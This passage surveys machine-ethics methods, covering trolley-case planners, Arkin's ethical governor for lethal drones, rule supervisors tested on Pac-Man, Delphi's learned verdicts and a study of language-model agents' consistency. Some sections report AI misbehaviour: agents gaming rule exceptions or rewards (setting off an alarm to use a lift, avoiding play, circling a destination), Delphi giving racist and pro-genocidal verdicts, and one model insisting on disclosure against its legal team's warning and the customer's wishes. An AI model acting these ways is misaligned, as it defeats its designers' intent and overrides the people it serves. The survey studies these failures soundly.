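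The participants then read the footbridge case. They rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the robot was to judge that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is. The experiment therefore measured whether people could predict the robot's judgement, whether or not they agreed with it.

The predictions depended strongly on the principle (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). Participants who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of the push than those who had read a utilitarian one. Participants who had read the short deontological explanation and those who had read the short utilitarian one had both read that pulling the lever is permissible, so only the reason could have led them to different predictions about the push.

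Contrastive explanations had no significant advantage, though two differences were close to significant. With contrastive explanations, the do-no-harm group was more inclined to expect the robot to approve of refraining (p = 0.065), which is correct. The deontological group was more inclined to expect it to reject both options (p = 0.07), which is wrong because the deontological test permits leaving the man alone. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the contrast for themselves.

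No group read a verdict without an explanation, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have done without one. The six groups add up to 242 people, not 245, and the figure of 944 in the main result fits an analysis that treated each person's four ratings as independent. Treating them that way probably overstates the precision, although the main effect is large. Krarup and colleagues add that people may understand principles with several conditions, such as double effect, only if the program also explains the principle.

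### Where a wrong verdict comes from

A wrong verdict can come from an error in the description, the values or the principle. If the description is wrong, events do not go as the program predicted. If the description leaves out a second person on the side track, switching principles does not help. The extracted reason does not reveal the omission either, because it can include only facts in the model. A contrastive question can sometimes expose the gap. If the conductor asks why the program did not sound the trolley's horn and the model has no horn, the program cannot build a plan that uses it, and somebody will notice that the option is missing.

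If a value is wrong, a critic accepts the predicted events but objects to one statement in the reason, such as the claim that Mr Smith's false belief is bad. The mistake will also affect other plans for the task that include the false belief.

If the principle is wrong, a critic can accept every statement in the reason for a verdict and still reject the verdict. The principle of double effect forbids a surgeon to amputate an infected finger because losing the finger is bad and is the means of saving the patient. Both statements are true, and raising the value of the patient's life doesn't change the verdict. A verdict that seems wrong under every reasonable description and set of values is evidence against the principle, though a defender can reply that the critic's intuition is mistaken.

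The program may also fail to apply the principle its designers intended. Lindner and Möllney's formal definition of "bad" contains a misprint, which Krarup and colleagues repeat in 2022. It defines a fact as bad if its value is greater than zero, when it should be less than zero. In the case with one person on each track, a program that followed the misprint would still forbid pulling the lever and permit refraining, but it would forbid pulling because pulling causes person 1 to survive and survival is bad. Someone who checked only the two verdicts would miss the error. The explanations in both papers use the correct sign, so the misprint seems to be only in the text, not in the program.

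### Changing one number

One way to find out what a verdict depends on is to change a value and run the test again. Suppose each survival in the switch case counts 0 instead of 1, so that only deaths matter. Pulling the lever still leads to the better outcome, at −1 against −5, and the utilitarian test still requires it. But double effect now forbids it:

| Condition of double effect | Survival worth 1 | Survival worth 0 |
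|---|---|---|
| No action is bad | Met | Met |
| At least one goal fact is good | Met: the five alive are worth 5 | Not met: they are worth 0 |
| No goal fact is bad | Met | Met |
| No harm is a means to the goal | Met | Met |
| The final state is worth more than 0 | Met: it is worth 4 | Not met: it is worth −1 |
| Verdict on pulling the lever | Permissible | Impermissible |

Both ways of assigning the values are defensible. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, note that one could value survival at 0 because it does not improve on the people's present state, although escaping danger does seem good. They add that their findings do not depend on the choice. The choice does not affect the utilitarian and Pareto tests they use, but it can affect the verdict under double effect.

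The check also shows that if each survival is worth v and each death −1, the state after pulling is worth 5v − 1, so double effect permits the pull only if v is greater than 0.2. But the utilitarian test requires the pull for any v of 0 or more.

The two tests behave differently because the utilitarian test compares outcomes with each other, while double effect compares them with zero, and the choice of zero is partly a convention. A modeller could rewrite the two affected conditions as comparisons, requiring the final state to be better than the result of doing nothing and the goal fact to be better than its opposite. The pull would then pass with either set of values, because −1 is better than −5 and having the five alive is better than having them dead. The push would still fail because it is a bad act that uses a death as a means. But the verdict would then depend on what the modeller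 counts as doing nothing.

A sensitivity check can show the people responsible that double effect permits the pull only if they value survival enough. The check cannot establish how much survival is worth, so they need to settle that before relying on the verdict.

### Comparing verdicts with people's judgements

Another check is to compare a machine's verdicts with people's. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that derives principles from cases on which ethicists agree. They tested the principles with what they call an ethical Turing test, in which the machine and an ethicist are given the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's.

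Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the program's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project.

The test also needs ethicists who agree. Anderson and Anderson accept this, and argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That would keep machines from deciding the switch case, on which even a single ethicist, Thomson, gave both answers. When ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson's program can at least show whether the ethicists see different relevant features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh the features differently.

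A program might also predict which decisions people find hard, if these are the ones on which the utilitarian and Pareto tests disagree, as Lindner and colleagues report in the HERA paper. The experiment behind this claim, by Kuhnert and colleagues, had 60 participants and only three dilemmas. The tests disagree on the switch case and on a case in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, and agree on the overweight boat. Participants saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision, on the assumption that they should aim to save lives:

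| Pair | Choices of the harder decision |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 and 16 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and the last difference is large. Kuhnert and colleagues also report the second difference as significant, but an exact two-sided test on 38 against 22 gives p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 limit. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how difficult their chosen dilemma was, and these ratings did not differ significantly.

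The tests agree on only one of the three dilemmas, the boat case, so any other unusual feature of that case could explain the result. For example, people may find it easier to sacrifice someone who is going to die anyway. The abstract *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) appears to report the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

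*Dual processes and moral conflict* gives some independent support for the broader idea. Its three experiments compared dilemmas in which utilitarian and deontological considerations pointed the same way with dilemmas in which they conflicted. When the considerations conflicted, people were less confident and found the decision harder, even while doing a demanding second task.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask people for advice when its principles conflict. However, people may judge a robot more harshly for showing doubt. According to the abstract of a 2018 pilot study by Stellmach and Lindner, 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision, with or without expressing uncertainty. Participants who did not already know the dilemma seemed to blame the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty. This does not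 justify making a robot pretend to be certain, but designers should expect honesty about hard cases to be unpopular.

People's judgements are also an inconsistent standard. Wiegmann and Waldmann's *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (2014) describes findings that people's judgement of one dilemma often affects their judgement of the next, but only when the dilemmas are presented in a particular order. Answers to a survey that always presents the switch case before the footbridge case may therefore partly reflect that order. Lindner and colleagues write that people might expect different ethical decisions from robots than from humans. If so, a program could match what people think a human bystander should do and still differ from what they want a robot to do.

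### What verification proves

Formal verification, such as Dennis and colleagues' model checking, proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, so the result does not depend on opinion. Baum and colleagues want guarantees of this kind before a system goes into use, so that people know what it will never do. Such guarantees are rare, and Dyoub and Lisi (2025) write in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most work on implementing machine ethics includes no evaluation or only an informal one.

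Dyoub and Lisi check ethical rules for structural errors. A rule may never apply because it needs a fact that nothing supplies. Two rules may reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, or several may depend on each other in a circle. Similar checks would be useful for planning tasks. Suppose a timed event kills someone when the trolley is on the middle track, but nothing can move the trolley there. A program can detect that this condition is never met, but such checks cannot reveal that the task description leaves out a middle track that exists in the real world.

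A successful proof shows that the program follows its principle as written, but not that the description matches the world, the values are reasonable or the principle is right. A verifier working from the misprinted definition of "bad" would approve a program that treats survival as a harm. It would also approve both double-effect verdicts on the lever, since each follows from its own values. Verification still helps someone investigating a wrong verdict, because if a proof covers the program, they can stop searching the code and examine the description, the values and the principle instead.

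## Checking each action against rules

A rule-based system checks each action while the robot is running. A planner or learned policy proposes the next action, and a separate program checks that action in the current situation against its prohibitions and obligations. The program then allows the action, vetoes it or replaces it, and repeats the check at the next step.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) contains nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, if a patient stops exercising during training, the robot must wait a minute and then show the next exercise. The rules limit the robot's behaviour but do not set its goals, so an engineer can add or remove a rule without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

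### The ethical governor

The ethical governor is a well-known early system of this kind. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues built it in 2009 to control a military robot's use of lethal force, and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Each rule includes a logical formula, a source and a plain-English description. Some rules come from the laws of war and others from the rules of engagement for one mission.

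When the robot proposes to fire, the governor takes four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions and vetoes the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations and vetoes the attack unless at least one of them requires it.
4. It searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least damage, and vetoes the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's military importance.

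Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor vetoed the attack because a cemetery is a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition applied, and the mission's rules required attacks on convoys. The governor chose a position for releasing its weapon that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

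Two scenarios can show that the software works as designed, but they are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes. The design also assumes that the robot can tell soldiers from civilians and accurately estimate its own certainty, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The governor relies on more than rules, because its fourth step predicts casualties and minimises them among the attacks that the rules allow.

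Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, and he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design. In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, he said the team had also developed a version for health care.

### Supervising an agent that learns

Rules are harder to impose on an agent that has learned its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The policy isn't written as rules, so people can't read it to find out what the agent will refuse to do.

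Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and colleagues added a "normative supervisor" to an agent. At each step, the supervisor receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts, works out which actions the rules forbid. The agent then picks the best remaining action according to its policy. If the rules forbid every action, the supervisor offers the ones that break the fewest rules and records the case for people to examine.

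The supervisor was tested on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. The supervisor added a rule against eating ghosts. The agent's only actions are moving and stopping, so other rules must define when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if an edible ghost is close enough to reach the same square.

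Over 1,000 games, an agent without the supervisor ate 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of the time. With the supervisor, it ate 0.04 and won 90.7%. The average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, largely because the agent rarely earned points for eating ghosts. Most of the remaining violations happened when ghosts had trapped the agent and every available move, including standing still, risked eating one.

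The test is a game, and the baseline is an agent with no ethical rules. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found this typical of the field, where teams rarely use the same test. Pac-Man is a partial exception, because *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a second supervisor, which uses a different reasoning program, and compares its results with those of the first.

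### What speaks for rules

The first advantage is speed. In the Pac-Man tests, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97, to reach its conclusions. Neufeld (2022) reports in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that the time grows only in proportion to the size of the set of rules and facts. By contrast, one more action in a plan can double the computation needed for the do-no-harm test. De Sanctis and colleagues report that their rules added negligible running time to the care robot.

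Rules are also clear. The governor can show the operator which rule blocked an attack, and anyone who disagrees can dispute that rule without knowing anything about planning. A rule such as "never push a person" is easier for the public to discuss than a table of moral values.

In some fields, programmers can draw on published codes, such as traffic law or the laws of war. This partly answers who should choose the values, since many people have already debated and accepted these codes. But translating a code into formulas can change it. The legal text behind the governor's cemetery rule forbids attacks on cultural property. The programmers chose a formula that forbids attacks on any target near it, which is stricter and may well be wise.

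Under the deontological test, checking each action against rules gives the same result as judging the whole plan, because a rule-based system that prohibits every bad action blocks exactly the plans that the test rejects.

### What a step-by-step check misses

A program that judges whole plans reaches its verdict earlier than one that checks each action. Suppose the maintenance robot plans to turn off the heating, fetch a tool from a locked flat without permission and then replace the leaking gas valve. A rule forbids entering flats without permission. The plan-judging program rejects the plan before the robot starts. The step-by-step check lets the robot turn off the heating and then blocks the second step. This leaves the flats cold and the valve still leaking, so the building's state scores −12, down from −8 at the start.

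Neufeld gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car must not enter private property. If the car doesn't detect that a road is private until it gets there, it has to turn back, although it could have taken another route from the start.

The Pac-Man experiments had the same problem. In one version of the large maze, the supervisor also kept the agent off the squares with the special pellets. The agent could still win without them, but it won only 13.9% of its games. This was partly because its policy kept ranking a move onto a forbidden square first, and the next-best action was sometimes to stand still.

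Neufeld's remedy was to use the rules during training too. Whenever the agent broke a rule, it received a penalty, and it learned to treat avoiding penalties as more important than scoring points. The test used a much smaller maze with one ghost:

| Agent in the small maze | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Trained on the rules, no supervisor | 82.0% | 0.142 |
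| Trained on the rules, with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts, but the agent lost many games it would otherwise have won. Training the agent on the rules let it plan with them in mind, but it still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. The agent with both the training and the supervisor won most often and almost never broke the rule.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested more directly what happens when an agent looks only at the next decision. A simulated rescue vehicle moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigns it one victim to rescue. Each victim must be picked up within 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule.

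They ran five versions of the agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios, under two conditions. In one condition, a move into a hazard zone took six units of time instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time, so breaking the rule had no practical cost:

| Agent | Picks up other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed, no time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
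| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

The utilitarian-deontic agent combines the rule with a calculation of what it would gain from a detour. A person on board is worth 50, a person delivered to safety 100 and a death −100, with deductions for time and hazards. When the agent comes near another victim, it compares its present situation with the one just after picking that victim up. The pickup adds 50 and the short detour subtracts only a few points, so the agent usually goes. The comparison does not include the assigned victim's death if the delay later causes it.

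The dutiful agent makes the same calculation but first checks whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time after the detour. In an example from the paper, the user assigns the agent to John, and it passes near another victim, Sheila. The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up Sheila, and John's time runs out. The dutiful agent predicts this, so it goes to John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

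Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, compared with 50.7% for the utilitarian-deontic agent. It also saved more people in total, 1.540 per scenario against 1.361. So on average, the dutiful agent did not have to give up lives to keep its commitment.

The additional check requires the agent to judge the rest of its plan. It has to predict the route to the new victim and from there to the assigned one, and compare the arrival time with the deadline. The agent would still have to work out what would happen after its next action, as a plan-judging program does, even if the check were written as the rule "never take a detour that makes the assigned rescue impossible".

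The comparison is flawed because Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also limited the dutiful agent to one extra rescue per mission. This limit probably explains part of its lead, since an agent that makes several detours has more chances to miss a deadline. But an agent can lose its assigned victim by making even one detour, and the dutiful agent completed as many assigned rescues as the deontic agent, which never makes detours, so the results suggest that the check worked.

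With the time penalty, the rule against entering hazard zones helped the deontic agent, because avoiding the zones saved time. The deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, against 72.6% for the amoral agent. Without the penalty, the amoral agent completed every rescue and the deontic agent missed almost a fifth. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so many of the missed victims were probably inside zones, where a sensible precaution kept the agent from saving them.

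A utilitarian could also object to the dutiful agent's check because it forbids a detour that would save two strangers but lose the assigned victim. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built the agent to preserve commitments, and their results do not settle how much a commitment should count against additional lives.

### Exceptions

Most rules that people live by have exceptions. Neufeld uses a traffic law that forbids cars to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. To apply it, a program needs at least four rules:

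- A car must not proceed at a red light.
- A car may turn right at a red light if this is safe.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

In ordinary logic the first three rules contradict each other when the road is clear, because turning right is both forbidden and permitted. Neufeld and colleagues use defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless another rule overrides it. To check whether the car may turn right, the program looks for a rule against turning, finds the red-light rule, and then looks for exceptions that apply. If nothing is within a metre, the permission blocks the prohibition and the car may turn. The permission does not apply if a cyclist is half a metre away, so the prohibition stands.

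These four rules still permit the turn if the cyclist is five metres away and approaching fast. The programmer can add a rule about speed, then another about wet roads, and so on. A program that predicted the collision would not need a separate rule for each cause, but it would need a description of the cyclist's motion.

The order of a rule's exceptions can matter as much as their content. The care robot's rule about showing the next exercise has three exceptions. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it stops the session and calls a nurse. To avoid unnecessary interruptions, De Sanctis and colleagues ordered these so that the robot considers a physical problem only after it has encouraged the patient. They acknowledge that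 the robot's ordinary software, rather than this rule, should deal with severe problems, but someone who read only the rule could easily think that it covered them.

An agent that learns may also find ways to trigger an exception to a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for an agent gaming its rules. Suppose a delivery robot may use a fast emergency lift only while the fire alarm is ringing. If no rule forbids setting off the alarm, the robot could learn to set it off and take the lift, and each action would pass the check.

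One of the Pac-Man tests had a similar exception, which allowed the agent to eat more ghosts once it had eaten one. In 1,000 games the agent broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the ban without exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues attributed the extra violations to the points the agent could now collect. But the agent broke the ban without exceptions at most 43 times, once per ghost, and the difference between that and 55 could easily be due to chance.

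### Conflicts between rules

Two rules can also conflict. In another of Neufeld's examples, a driver must not exceed the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. In defeasible logic, the programmer can give the second rule priority, and speeding then counts as fully compliant.

That seems right if the driver did not cause the emergency. But an agent can also create its own conflict, for instance by promising two patients that it will be with each of them at noon. Neufeld would like to penalise such an agent whichever promise it breaks, so that it learns to avoid the situation, but the method treats both kinds of conflict alike. Telling them apart requires looking at the agent's earlier actions, which a check on the present action leaves out.

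Strict priorities among rules cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, imagine a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage. They therefore train the agent with penalties for breaking each rule, chosen so that a large improvement on a less important rule can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

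One test used two conflicting Pac-Man rules. The more important one requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and the other forbids eating ghosts. An agent trained with one learning method broke the first rule in about 4% of games and the second about once per game, which is close to the best possible compromise.

An agent trained with another method, under the same penalties, broke the first rule in 41% of games but ate a ghost in fewer than 10%. It must have done neither in about half its games, so its score never reached 100 in those games. It kept both rules by hardly playing, and won only 18% of games. The penalties had been chosen for the first method, which put the second at a disadvantage. Still, the same rules and penalties can produce very different behaviour, and someone has to choose how far one rule may give way to another, which requires the kind of weighing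 that many people hope rules will avoid.

### Cases that no rule covers

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object that rules written in advance are brittle when a situation is new or morally unclear. They prefer that agents learn stable good habits. Yet the design they sketch, which they have not tested, still begins with a filter of rules that the agent may never break.

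Defeasible logic does not remove this problem, because it can only choose between rules that somebody has written. Programmers therefore have to decide what happens when no rule applies. The Pac-Man supervisor allows whatever the rules do not forbid, while the ethical governor vetoes an attack unless a rule requires it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a program that permits an action only if it can prove that a stated permission covers the action and that no prohibition defeats that permission. A specific prohibition defeats a general permission, so a robot that may enter rooms but not bedrooms will stay out of the bedrooms.

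Forbidding every action that no rule permits is sensible for weapons, because wrongly doing nothing is usually safer than wrongly acting. It is less suitable for a rescue robot, which would do nothing in any emergency its designers had not foreseen.

At the switch, a robot whose rules do not mention levers will leave the five to die if it forbids actions by default. If it allows them by default, it may pull the lever and save the five. But it may also pull the lever when the five are on the side track and the one man is on the main track, because its rules treat the two situations alike.

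## Learning moral judgements from data

Programmers can write rules only for cases they foresee. Instead of writing rules, they can collect people's judgements on particular cases and have a program generalise from them. Some of these programs produce a principle that anyone can read, while others only predict the verdict people would give. Today's language models mostly learn ways of behaving instead.

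### Principles learned from agreed cases

Anderson and Anderson's program GenEth learns a principle for one kind of dilemma from cases on which ethicists agree. In their main example, a car's computer must decide whether to take control from the driver. An ethicist names the features that matter, such as staying in the lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and gives each option a whole-number grade on each feature. The program subtracts the worse option's grades from the better option's.

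Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the scores for leaving the driver alone are subtracted from those for taking control, giving +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy. The same case with the signs reversed is a counterexample, which the principle must reject.

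GenEth starts with a principle that accepts everything and raises its minimum requirements until it rejects every counterexample. If that also excludes a genuine case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After six driving cases, it prefers one option to another if at least one of these is true:

- The option does better at staying in the lane.
- It does better at preventing a collision.
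- It does better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The computer stops a driver who speeds for no reason, but not one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. Anyone can trace each clause to the cases behind it. Anderson and Anderson chose clauses over numerical weights because they had shown earlier that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact.

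GenEth can also detect when a description leaves something out. Suppose an ethicist enters the switch and footbridge cases with preventing deaths as the only feature, and judges that pulling the lever is better than standing by, but standing by is better than pushing the man. The differences are +4 and −4, so each judgement is a counterexample to the other. The program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer grade. The program cannot determine which feature to add. If the ethicist adds "shoves a person", the principle can permit pulling the lever in Thomson's loop case, but if the ethicist adds "needs a person's body", it may not.

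The principle can also go wrong on cases outside its training. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control is preferable under the first clause because it would keep the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third because it would spare the pedestrian. The principle ranks each option above the other, so Anderson and Anderson's scheme treats them as equally good. Training on one more agreed case would correct this, but someone has to think of that case.

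### Reasons learned from corrections

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that learns its reasons while it acts, a design proposed in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a small simulated world. People sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can knock someone off the bridge by colliding with them.

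The agent stores rules that link a fact to a duty, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". When two duties conflict and the agent has no ranking for them, it picks one at random. If the agent neglects a duty, a "moral judge" names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds the rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it just followed. Separate neural networks learn how to deliver, how to rescue and which moves risk pushing someone.

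In the main experiment, the judge taught the agent to rank its duty to rescue people above its duty not to push them. Someone fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs, and the agent rescued someone every time. It pushed a person off the bridge 44 times, and its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, which fits the ranking it had learned. But Dargasz wrote the program that acted as judge, so the experiment shows that the agent can learn a given set of reasons, not that people can teach it good ones. Judges who disagreed could also cause trouble, because the update rule, as Dargasz describes it, would rank each of two rules above the other.

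The ranking also ignores how likely a rescue is to succeed. Dargasz started the agent 1,000 times in a position where the duties conflicted, with a one-in-two chance that a collision would push the person off:

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

Dargasz argues that the ranking is still sound because the judge did not know these odds, but concedes that the second result makes it harder to accept. The ranking also does not depend on how many people are affected. An agent with only these two rules would push the heavy man off the footbridge whether that saved five people or one.

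An agent can also give readable reasons and still understand a duty differently from its teacher. In one case, the judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge. But the network had learned from penalties for actually pushing people, so the agent walked onto the bridge and stopped just short of them.

### Predicting what people would say

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that learned to give moral verdicts without being taught rules. It was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from four existing collections. A user types a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi needs no formal model of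 bears, children or dangers to make these judgements.

On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on the same collections that supplied the test, while GPT-4 had received no examples. Including examples in the prompt raised the score of GPT-3, a much older model, from 60.2% to 82.8%. Still, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, so it had not just memorised the answers.

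The figure measures agreement with particular people, who were mostly educated, white and American. Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, and about 6% of those that mentioned wealth or social class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect predictions about how poor people are treated rather than judgements about how they should be treated.

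Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors to Delphi's public website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, after which the site added disclaimers. Delphi also accepted spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children, but called spending 15 billion wasteful.

To fix Delphi's errors, Jiang and colleagues had crowdworkers correct its answers to 78,131 questions from the website, then trained a new version on the corrections. This reduced the error rate on the rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%.

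Delphi's developers also built a hybrid that adds explicit rules. It rewords the situation, breaks it into parts and asks Delphi for a verdict on each, then applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Some of these verdicts contradict each other. In "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", for example, the genocide is negative and the greater good is positive. A solver then looks for the final verdict that fits best with the others. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on hostile questions from the website and 2.0% worse on the ordinary test. Unlike Delphi alone, it lets a user see which rule or part led to a verdict.

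### Conduct shaped by rewards

Reinforcement learning can also shape conduct through rewards alone, without rules or verdicts. Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with one trained by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. This method calculates how much weight moral rewards need for the highest-scoring behaviour to always put duties first. The weight is 0.53 if the agent always starts from the same place, but 3.56 if it can start anywhere, because an agent one step from its destination needs a strong incentive to turn back for a drowning person.

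| Result over 1,000 test runs | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues, out of runs in which someone fell | 631 of 631 | 874 of 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |
| Rescues on another map, after the danger spot moved | 99 of 396 | 61 of 791 |

The reward-trained agent pushed nobody because it had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time. It therefore fulfilled both duties, whereas the reason-based agent treated them as conflicting and followed its ranking. Judging a whole course of action has this advantage over choosing between duties at each step.

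But the agent had partly learned when and where events happened on one map. It even went to the place where a person would later fall in, and waited there. When Dargasz moved that place, both agents mostly failed. Repairing the reason-based agent required retraining only its rescue network, while the other agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map with four people, computing the weight took longer than Dargasz's two-hour limit.

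Rewards can also lead an agent to learn unintended behaviour. A training run ended as soon as the agent delivered its package, so it could not earn a reward for any rescue after that. In one test, the agent walked around its destination instead of stepping onto it.

Companies also use rewards to shape the conduct of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and the training turns their choices into rewards. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaces some of this feedback with written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. A model then applies the same principles to choose between further answers, and these choices supply the rewards.

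Anyone can read such principles, as they can GenEth's. GenEth computes each verdict from its principle, but a language model learns its principles during training and is not guaranteed to check a particular answer against them. Readers can learn from the text what the developers wanted, but they have to test the model to find out whether it behaves that way.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training maximises a number. But that describes the training method, and a model may learn to respect promises if people reward answers for doing so whatever the consequences. It is harder to answer their other concerns, that developers have to decide whose feedback counts and must retrain the model when people's values change.

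### Whether language models judge consistently

If a model has learned a moral standard, irrelevant changes in wording should not affect its verdicts. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents in three invented jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. In another, an agent can try to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent can tell a customer about a financial company's data policy instead of sending a link.

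Both options are defensible in each case, so Libert and colleagues did not score which one an agent chose. They scored four properties of its choices:

- **Stability:** Rewording the scenario does not change how often the agent acts.
- **Monotonicity:** As the stakes rise, the agent acts steadily more often, steadily less often or equally often, without going back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** The agent does not act about half the time, as if tossing a coin.
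- **Pareto viability:** When everyone involved prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the agent chooses it.

They wrote five wordings of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran each combination 100 times, with further runs for the fourth property. A combined score runs from 0 to 1. These are five of the nine models:

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Elderly customer | Largest change from rewording, in percentage points |
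|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

A change of 99 points means an agent almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, with the same facts and stakes. A good score on one job did not predict a good score on the next. Consistent agents could also be stubborn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the data policy almost every time, but kept insisting on disclosure even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

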